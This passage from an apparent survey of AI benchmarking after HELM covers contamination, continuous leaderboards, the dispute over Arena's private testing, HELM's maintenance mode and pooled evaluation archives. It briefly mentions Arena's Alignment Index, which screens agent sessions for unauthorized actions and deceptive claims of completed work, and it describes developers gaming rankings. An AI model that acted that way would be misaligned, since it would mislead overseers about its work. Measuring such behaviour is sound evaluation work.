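Curators can fix saturation with harder questions, which can be public. They can fix a misleading safety average by reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, which requires no new questions. If the scoring tool has changed, they can re-score saved answers, provided a suitable tool exists. If the model has changed, they need to rerun the test on the current version. Secret questions wouldn't help with that, and curators can't retest a version that its developer has withdrawn, even for a new edition.

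Contamination is harder to repair because publishing the questions exposes them to future training. A new public edition works only until models train on it, and making the test longer doesn't solve the problem. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, express this as a limit on the error of a fixed test:

chance of an error larger than ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2n(ε − Δ)²), when Δ is smaller than ε

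Here n is the number of questions, ε is the largest error the evaluator will accept, and Δ is the gap between average scores on the original kind of question and on the current kind. With 1,000 questions and an acceptable error of 5 points, the chance of a larger error is at most 1.3% if there is no gap and at most 90% if the gap is 3 points. Once the gap reaches 5 points, the formula gives no useful bound, however many questions the test has.

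An evaluator who draws 1,000 fresh questions each time keeps the risk within the 1.3% limit in every round, although the risks add up to about 13% over ten rounds. The formula doesn't show how quickly real tests lose value. Muhamed and colleagues attribute a growing gap to memorization, but a change in topics or language could also cause one.

*Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) points out that secret questions avoid the problem only if developers never see them. Keeping them hidden is difficult with a commercial model, because evaluators have to send the questions to a service that the model's developer may run. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking individual questions and answers, and allowing those checks was one of HELM's main strengths. *M-GATE* keeps its live test secret anyway and publishes only examples that are not in it. LLMEval-Fair's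 team has since released its whole question bank, so future models can train on it.

Fresh questions can remain open to inspection after each round, but they also need checking. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a test set isn't necessarily clean just because it was published recently, since a new question may paraphrase an old one. Changing the questions also makes progress harder to track. Average scores for the same models on *LiveBench* (2024) fell by about 1.2% between the first set of questions and a later one because the questions had become harder. A reader who didn't know this could have concluded that the models had become worse.

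## Evaluation that is updated continuously, 2023 to 2026

Evaluators use the word "continuous" for four kinds of updating, each of which deals with a different weakness of a fixed test:

- *Adding models.* New models take the existing tests soon after release, so the ranking covers models that people can use now.
- *Adding questions.* Fresh questions make it less likely that a model saw the answers in training.
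- *Replacing tests.* Harder tests take over from ones on which all the leading models score near the maximum.
- *Repeating tests.* The same model takes the same test again, which can reveal changes its developer made after release.

HELM mainly added models. Its team replaced tests by launching new leaderboards, so a model's old scores did not carry over.

### New models on the same tests

The Open LLM Leaderboard shows the limits of only adding models, which doesn't make old questions fresher or harder. Hugging Face launched it in 2023 and ran a fixed set of tests on open models that users submitted. It grew to cover thousands of models, far more than HELM. Hugging Face switched to harder tests in June 2024 and retired the leaderboard in March 2025, more than a year before HELM's team stopped adding results.

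Automatic testing can also spread a budget too thinly. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a leaderboard, led from Germany's development ministry, that checks for popular new models every day and tests them in up to 200 languages. It limits costs by testing each model on only ten questions per task in each language. If a model could answer 80% of all such questions, its score on ten of them would typically be off by about 13 percentage points through chance alone. Averages over many languages are much steadier, but someone choosing a model for Swahili would need results from more questions.

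### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The questions are new every day, and visitors keep voting on models that are still in use.

Arena can't simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the ratings that best fit all the votes:

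chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

This is the same kind of curve that the Rasch model uses, with an opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty. If A's rating is 100 points above B's, A should win 64% of their battles. If B's rating is also 100 points above C's, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. The method assumes that the battles are a fair sample and that one scale can describe every model's strength.

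The votes measure preference, so a polished wrong answer can beat a clumsy correct one.

Arena publishes results for new models much faster than HELM did. Release dates from Epoch AI, a research group, and listing dates from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* show the delay for six prominent models in 2026.

| Model | Public release | First results on Arena's text leaderboard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
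| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 19 May | 0 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 10 June | 1 day |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 27 July | 3 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 27 April | 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 6 June | 9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 31 July | 22 days |

The median delay is between three and four days. For the five models from 2023 whose HELM delays are known, it was 43 days.

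Arena can probably publish results quickly because it tests models before their release. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, so a result on release day suggests that Arena had already been collecting votes. The policy lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, a practice that led to the most serious dispute about the leaderboard.

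### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues analyzed 2 million battles and 243 models, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers tested several private versions of a model at once and could choose which result to make public. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten, and academic labs had none.

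Choosing the highest-rated of several versions raises the score even if the versions are identical, because every rating includes some luck. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, a rating's typical chance error is about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical versions would therefore average about 14 points above its true rating. LMArena gives a similar estimate of about 11 points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after the release.

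Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect from a simulation, but their paper is inconsistent about its size, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. That objection is a good reason to ignore the exact figures, but it doesn't remove the bias.

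The researchers got more useful evidence from tests on the real platform. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena was right that a 17-point gap is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer who can choose which rating to publish can still use that noise to rank above those four models.

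The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of this gap may be chance too. LMArena considers any real difference a benefit, because private testing helps developers find and release their best version. The version that wins the most votes is the best for Arena's visitors, but may not be the best for a company that needs accurate summaries.

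Meta's Llama 4 entry on the LMArena leaderboard was a version customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the battles and said it would add the downloadable version.

Part of the dispute was about who benefits from the data visitors provide. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. LMArena objected to a figure of under 9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. However, the lower figure covers only models the researchers classed as fully open source. They list another 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

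When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions, and a language model grades the answers. As LMArena pointed out, the experiment doesn't show how much the same training would raise a rating based on human votes.

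Neither side is neutral. The study's lead researchers work for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on Arena. LMArena became a company in 2025 and depends on developers for early access to new models.

Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. The researchers had found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Under the April 2026 policy, Arena keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough votes arrive after its release. But developers can still test several private versions and receive the results privately, although the researchers had asked Arena to publish every such result permanently.

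### New questions with checkable answers

LiveBench uses new questions without relying on voters. Its team set out to add and update questions every month, drawing on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. Every question has a correct answer that a program can check, so a model gains nothing from a more appealing style. For the same reason, LiveBench can't test many common uses that have no single correct answer, such as writing a tactful email.

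Changing the questions makes scores from different months hard to compare. *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, by Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), proposes a way to add questions while keeping the old results useful. ONEBench puts individual questions from many benchmarks into one growing pool, and no model has to answer all of them. Its data for language models come from HELM, the Open LLM Leaderboard and Arena.

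These sources use different units, including right-or-wrong answers, summary scores and votes. ONEBench therefore converts the results for each question into a ranking of the models that answered it. It then estimates each model's strength with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Arena's method to rankings of more than two models. If a, b and c are the strengths of models A, B and C:

chance of the ranking A, B, C = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c)

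If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, A comes first half the time, and B then beats C two-thirds of the time. The chance of the ranking A, B, C is 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three.

Ghosh and colleagues compared their rankings with rankings by mean score. On HELM's data, Kendall's tau was 0.88, which means the two rankings put about 94% of model pairs in the same order. Arena's method reached 0.85. The ranking stayed accurate when they removed up to 95% of the measurements at random.

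Real gaps are rarely random, however. Evaluators tend to run new models on new tests, and developers withdraw old models, so there may be few questions that both old and new models have been tested on. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work in that case.

ONEBench also lets users search for a topic, such as immunology, and rank models on the matching questions. These rankings differ from the overall ranking partly because of the topic, but when there are few questions, much of the difference comes from the small sample. Rankings from 100 matching questions had an average tau of 0.68 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.78 for 100 randomly chosen questions. With 10,000 questions, the figures were 0.91 and 0.98.

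### Replacing tests without losing the scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, updates its Intelligence Index by replacing whole tests. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes the index as closely watched. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Six of the tests, with 70% of the weight, require models to use tools.

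Another 14 tests are on a legacy list and no longer count toward the index. They include a 2025 mathematics competition and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Some are older versions of tests that still count, such as FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the index has replaced with versions 2.0 and 4.0.

A new set of tests changes what a score means. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 31B a score of 39 in April 2026 and gave Inkling 2 Mini a 20 in November. A reader would have to check that both scores came from the same version of the index before comparing them. Retesting older models solves this problem but can be expensive. When the index had ten tests, running it cost $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro and $1,888 for Grok 4, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*.

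The Epoch Capabilities Index puts different benchmarks on one scale, so models can be compared even if they were evaluated on different ones. Epoch AI uses the same formula as the study of eight safety benchmarks, but it estimates a difficulty and a slope (the discrimination parameter) for each whole benchmark instead of each question.

Suppose every slope is 1. On an easy benchmark, an old model scores 50% and a newer one scores 90%, so the newer model's ability is 2.2 higher. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 30% and the latest model scores 70%, a further difference of 1.7. The latest model's ability is therefore 3.9 higher than the old model's. These two models have no benchmark in common and can be compared only because the newer model was scored on both benchmarks.

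Epoch AI converts these abilities into index scores by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
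| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The index is good at measuring progress over several years, which HELM's separate leaderboards can't do. It is much less useful for choosing a current model, because the intervals for the top three overlap almost completely. A single score also hides uneven abilities.

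A third approach keeps the old questions and extends the scale only when necessary. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) use nine reference models to estimate how difficult each question is, then hold those difficulties fixed. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the existing questions, a search program creates new ones that the model passes about half the time. The reference models also answer the new questions, so that their difficulty can be placed on the original scale. Placing them could become harder as models improve, because when all nine reference models fail a question, the results show only that it is very hard for them.

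### Testing the same model every day

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark small enough to run every day. It has just over 100 tests in 11 groups, covering everyday tasks such as identifying a bird, finding a route on a transit map and counting the clothes in a closet. Every test has one correct answer, and a program gives credit only for an exact match. The team starts the tests at 2 a.m. and posts the results on a public website.

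A complete GardenBench run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour. Running it daily for a year would cost about $18,000, less than half the fees for HELM's first report. For comparison, the researchers cite a cost of $26,000 for testing one model, GPT-6 Astra, on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Testing every model daily is still too expensive for GardenBench, so it tests five of its 16 models less often, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which had the highest scores.

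From 17 to 31 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol led on 17 August, and GPT-5.5 led on 23 and 26 August. The team lists GPT-5.5 among the models it tests weekly, so the comparison on at least one of those last two dates probably used an older score.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues treat such changes as evidence that models may improve or get worse after release, but chance alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always gets the same result on 80 of 100 tests and has an even chance of passing each of the other 20. On a typical day, its score will be about 2 points above or below its average, which is enough to reverse a 1-point lead. The team could separate chance from real change by running the tests several times on the same day and comparing the variation within a day with the variation between days.

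An earlier trial may have detected a real change. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had modified the model. But one small drop is weak evidence compared with GPT-4's sharp fall on questions about prime numbers in 2023.

Exact matching also brought back a problem from HELM Lite. Anthropic's models often added their reasoning despite instructions to give only the answer, and lost credit even when the answer was correct. This makes the scores a poor guide for the everyday users GardenBench is meant to serve.

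### Speed and breadth compared with HELM

Google's releases in autumn 2026 show why the speed of evaluation matters. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了* (杨, 2026) reported that it was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks. The releases were about 16 days apart on average. According to Fortune, Google's previous run of four models, all in its cheaper Flash series, had taken 106 days.

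Arena listed Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, seven weeks before Neon was released, and Artificial Analysis published results for Neon within days. A delay as long as HELM's median would have lasted almost all of those seven weeks.

| System | Delay for new models | Comparability over time | Metrics beyond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 8 to 280 days | Within one version of a leaderboard | Seven kinds of metric in 2022, later divided among leaderboards |
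| Arena | 0 to 22 days | Limited, because voters, prompts and scoring rules change | Human preference and the behavior of agents |
| LiveBench | No fixed delay | Limited, because the questions change | None |
| ONEBench | Depends on its sources | Good if enough models share questions | Several, but merged into one ranking |
| Artificial Analysis | Days | Within one version of the index | Hallucination, cost and openness |
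| Epoch Capabilities Index | Depends on its sources | One scale for models since 2023 | None |
| GardenBench | No fixed delay | Good while the tests stay the same | Cost, response time and daily variation |

The systems also differ in how much outsiders can check and in who controls them.

| System | Published prompts and outputs | Who chooses the tests | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Both | Stanford and its partners | Stanford, with credits and money from companies |
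| Arena | A fraction of the data | Visitors write prompts, and Arena sets the rules | Arena, a company |
| LiveBench | Both | The LiveBench team | Abacus.AI, an AI company, and research partners |
| ONEBench | Questions and results from public sources | Contributors, and users who select topics | Public and charitable grants |
| Artificial Analysis | Prompt templates, but five of nine tests are private | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis, a company |
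| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores and their uncertainty | Epoch AI | Epoch AI, a nonprofit |
| GardenBench | Example prompts and daily scores | The GardenBench team | Canadian research grants |

Continuous systems have given up some of the original HELM's breadth, but speed isn't the only reason, since HELM Lite also dropped most of the seven metrics even though it was a dated leaderboard. The newer systems tend to keep measurements that require almost nothing extra, such as price and response time, which evaluators can record while a model answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 12B*, a typical page about a single model, reports the cost per task and an openness score alongside the results.

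Some of the added metrics have little effect on the ranking. Artificial Analysis gives avoiding hallucination a 5% weight in its index. It counts a hallucination when a model gives a wrong answer but could have declined to answer. A model that reduced its hallucination rate from 60% to 20% would gain only 2 points on the index.

On 8 October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index that checks real agent sessions for unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completed work. HELM measured nothing comparable in 2022. But none of the six continuous systems includes bias, toxicity or fairness between groups in its main ranking. Frequently updated evaluations can cover such properties, since the approach that extends its scale with new questions already covers refusals of harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and the tendency to give in to a user's wrong opinion.

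These systems also have curators, whose decisions can change a ranking even when the models stay the same. On 12 October 2026, Arena redefined its score for how well agents use a computer's command line, which changed many models' scores. The old score measured how quickly a model recovered from errors, so a model that made no errors earned no credit. In May, Arena had begun counting votes from a new source with longer and harder prompts. It had to adjust the ratings because these voters favored the answer on the left and models had an advantage when the earlier part of the conversation came from their own company.

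Artificial Analysis decides how much each test counts, and private tests, which readers can't check, make up 60% of the index. ONEBench gives users more control, though a developer could use that control to search for a topic on which its own model ranks first.

Arena announces changes to its rules and publishes its ranking code, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on the fraction of votes it releases.

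## HELM stops adding results in June 2026

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the software and existing leaderboards available on a best-effort basis but add no new features or evaluations. They answer questions and deal with significant bugs when they have time, and there is no fixed schedule for new versions. They can still correct old results, as they did for HELM Arabic on 3 June.

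The maintainers still accept some code from outsiders, who can add notable models and scenarios, repair connections to commercial services and fix significant bugs. A model or scenario is notable if it is widely adopted in industry or academia, comes from a peer-reviewed publication or significantly interests a particular community. The maintainers don't want large new features, slightly modified versions of existing models or "homebrew" scenarios. A contributor could add a model released in December 2026 and test it with HELM's software, but the official leaderboards would not include the result.

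The maintainers have also stopped actively supporting research collaborations, citing a "lack of bandwidth". They give no reason for the rest of the policy. Anyone may develop a separate version of the software if they credit HELM and don't claim Stanford's endorsement.

### Why old results are hard to repeat

The maintainers expect the core software to work for an extended period, but many of HELM's models and scenarios depend on outside services. A volunteer can update HELM's connection to a service if the company changes how it accepts requests, but no change to HELM's code can bring back a model the company withdraws. Most of the models in HELM's first results face this risk because they were never open to download. The original toxicity scores will have a similar problem once Perspective API closes.

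Open models avoid the problem of withdrawal, but their results can still be hard to repeat. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) ran three of them (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM scenarios and compared the score on each question with HELM's official record. They matched the questions by content instead of ID number.

On Entity-Matching, a test that asks whether two product listings describe the same item, both sets of results had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but no question appeared in both sets. HELM's software picks the questions from a table by a random procedure that should give the same selection every time. A newer version of pandas, a common data-processing library, had put the rows in a different order, so the procedure picked different questions. When the researchers went back to the older software, they got the official questions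 again. Anyone who had matched the results by ID number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without noticing.

The official results contained an error on a reasoning test. HELM's records showed that Pythia had returned empty answers and scored zero, but in the new run it wrote answers and scored low but above zero. The official zero therefore reflected a technical failure rather than the model's ability. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and the researchers attribute the rest to randomness in text generation. Some smaller differences remained unexplained.

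### What outlasts the leaderboards

HELM's rankings become less useful for choosing a model as the ranked models go out of date, but researchers can keep using the underlying records. Perlitz and colleagues used them to design a benchmark that needs less compute, Pozzobon and colleagues used them to show that a toxicity detector had changed, and Gordienko and colleagues used them to study how easily a developer could rig a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues needed only the score for each subject, but Pozzobon and colleagues needed the text that the models had written, which most leaderboards don't publish.

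Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues make the general case for publishing such records in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023). They argue that an average hides where a system fails, so researchers should break down their results by the features of the task that might affect performance and publish the result for every question. Other researchers can then look for patterns that the original team never considered.

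Suppose two models each answer 80% of the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a company runs both and has a person check only the questions on which they disagree. If the models fail on the same 200 questions, they agree on every answer, and the person finds none of the mistakes. If they have no failed question in common, they disagree on 400, and the person finds every mistake. The models' averages are the same in both cases, so the company couldn't tell from them whether the check would work.

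Results for individual questions can also expose faults in the test. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak models get right, the answer key may be wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes a method that uses such patterns to flag questions for experts to check. The report gives the share of invalid questions as 2% for the mathematics part of MMLU and 42% for GSM8K, which HELM Lite also used. But the chart behind these figures is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. If so, the experts confirmed 21 faulty questions in GSM8K, and the error rate for the whole test is probably much lower than 42%.

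Publishing everything risks contamination, and some test material is dangerous in itself. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute to be as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold details such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. A possible compromise is to publish the score on each question without the question's text. Outsiders could then study which questions are hard and where models disagree, but they couldn't check the answer key.

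### Pooling results from many evaluators

The EvalEval Coalition, which says it is hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, is building a shared archive that doesn't depend on one team running every test. It launched the archive, Every Eval Ever, in February 2026. Yifan Mai, who worked on several HELM leaderboards, co-wrote the paper of the same name. In September, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented joint work by the coalition and the UK AI Security Institute, which develops Inspect, a widely used program for testing models. The archive can automatically convert results from both Inspect and HELM into its own format.

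Each record in the archive describes one evaluation of one model:

- *Source.* Who ran the test, and whether they developed the model.
- *Model.* Which model they tested, and the service or software they used to run it.
- *Settings.* Choices such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
- *Results.* Each score, its possible range, whether higher is better, and any estimate of uncertainty.
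- *Individual answers (optional).* The prompts, outputs, reference answers and scores, plus the tool calls if the system is an agent.

Developers, independent evaluators and leaderboard operators can contribute to the archive. By May 2026 it had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and about 2% from the Stanford center behind HELM. Much of the archive therefore repeats published scores, often without the models' answers.

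A program checks every record for missing information, values of the wrong type and possible duplicates before the archive accepts it, but it doesn't check whether the score is right. The coalition also runs a website called Evaluation Cards, where a result gets a stronger "reproducibility signal" if the evaluator discloses details such as the reasoning budget and the software version, according to EvalEval. The signal shows whether outsiders have enough information to repeat a test, not whether anyone has succeeded.

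Running the test again is a much stronger check, as the errors in HELM's records show, and it is stronger still when several teams do it. In a joint exercise by American, British and Singaporean institutes, described by the US standards agency NIST, Singapore's score on GSM8K rose from 89.9 to 96.2 after debugging. The other two teams got 94.8 and 96.4. A team working alone might have had no reason to doubt the 89.9.

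When two records conflict, the archive keeps both. The open model LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7% on MMLU with HELM's software and 48.8% with EleutherAI's. A reader who finds both records can see that the software differed. The maintainers don't decide which of two valid tests is correct, and they never rewrite an accepted record. To correct a mistake, they add a new record and link it to the old one. A retracted record stays in the archive with a note explaining the retraction, so that researchers can still repeat earlier studies that used it.

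HELM's team made scores comparable by giving every model the same questions and prompts, while the archive accepts results from any setup and leaves readers to judge which ones they can compare. Many records lack the information readers need to do this. About 99% don't identify the service that ran the model, and only 23% on average include the temperature, according to an analysis by Batzner and colleagues that gave each of the archive's 31 data formats equal weight. HELM also required every model to be run on every core test. The archive has no equivalent rule, so a developer could contribute only favorable scores for its own model. Five companies made 23 of the 24 AI systems with the most results.

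A major advantage of the archive is that nobody has to pay to repeat all the tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating them would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one. They assume 120,000 tokens per result before adding the cost of a grading model. HELM's original runs averaged about 2.5 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many, so the saving could be much larger.

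Even when the work is shared, somebody still has to find time for maintenance. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a study of a shared collection of tests, found that evaluations need specialized infrastructure, careful statistics and more coordination between contributors than ordinary software does.

### Who reports more than capability

By March 2026 there was a good commercial reason to measure more than capability. According to Stanford HAI, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena. With a 22-point lead, the higher-rated model would be expected to win only about 53% of visitors' votes, so a buyer might reasonably choose between these models on price, speed or reliability.

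The archive's results for agents show how much cost can vary. On CocoaBench, two agents that used GPT-5.4 both succeeded on 45.1% of tasks, but one cost $111 to test and the other $166. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 77.8% of the time for $87 with one scaffold and 42.2% of the time for $169 with another. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better than Opus 4.5 with the second scaffold, succeeding 51.1% of the time, though it also cost more.

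Developers have shown less interest in social effects. Stanford HAI cites 2025 research that found developers' reporting of bias and environmental impact was "often sparse and declining". Independent researchers tested more rigorously for harmful content and for differences in performance between groups. But outsiders can't fill every gap, because some facts, such as what data a model was trained on, are known only to the developer.

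New guidance for independent evaluators also concentrates on capability. In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, as well as most questions specific to agents. It covers bias and calibration only as things to check in the grader. These omissions are a choice of scope, and the network may cover the missing areas later, but an organization that followed only this document would mostly produce capability scores.

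Unlike HELM, the guidance lets evaluators adjust the prompt for each model when they want to know the best it can do. It recommends that they always score the outputs in the same way. Adjusting prompts would have helped with HELM's results on OpenBookQA, where the question format determined which of two models scored higher. It also makes the result depend on how hard the evaluators try with each model, so the network asks them to document every change and its effect.

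NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators toward measuring properties a machine can score easily, a weakness HELM shared. The network's remedy is to compare automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

Of HELM's seven original concerns, accuracy and the commercial side of efficiency are in the best shape.

| Concern in 2022 | Reporting in 2026 |
|---|---|
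| Accuracy | Standard everywhere |
| Efficiency | Price and speed are common, but developers report less about environmental impact |
| Toxicity | Mainly tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and independent tests for harmful content |
| Bias | Sparse and declining among developers |
| Fairness | Mainly independent studies of differences between groups |
| Robustness | Few tests with typos, but some of consistency and deliberate attacks |
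| Calibration | Rare, though some indexes report hallucination rates |

The evidence on robustness and calibration is weaker than that on bias because it comes from what prominent leaderboards include rather than a count of developers' reports. Evaluators still test both, in altered forms. *Humanity's First Exam* tests whether a model answers close variants of a question consistently, which is probably more useful to most buyers than knowing how it handles extra spaces between words.

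The hallucination rate is a less satisfactory substitute for calibration, because it doesn't show whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In 2026, a company that wants to act only on a model's confident answers would usually have to test this itself.
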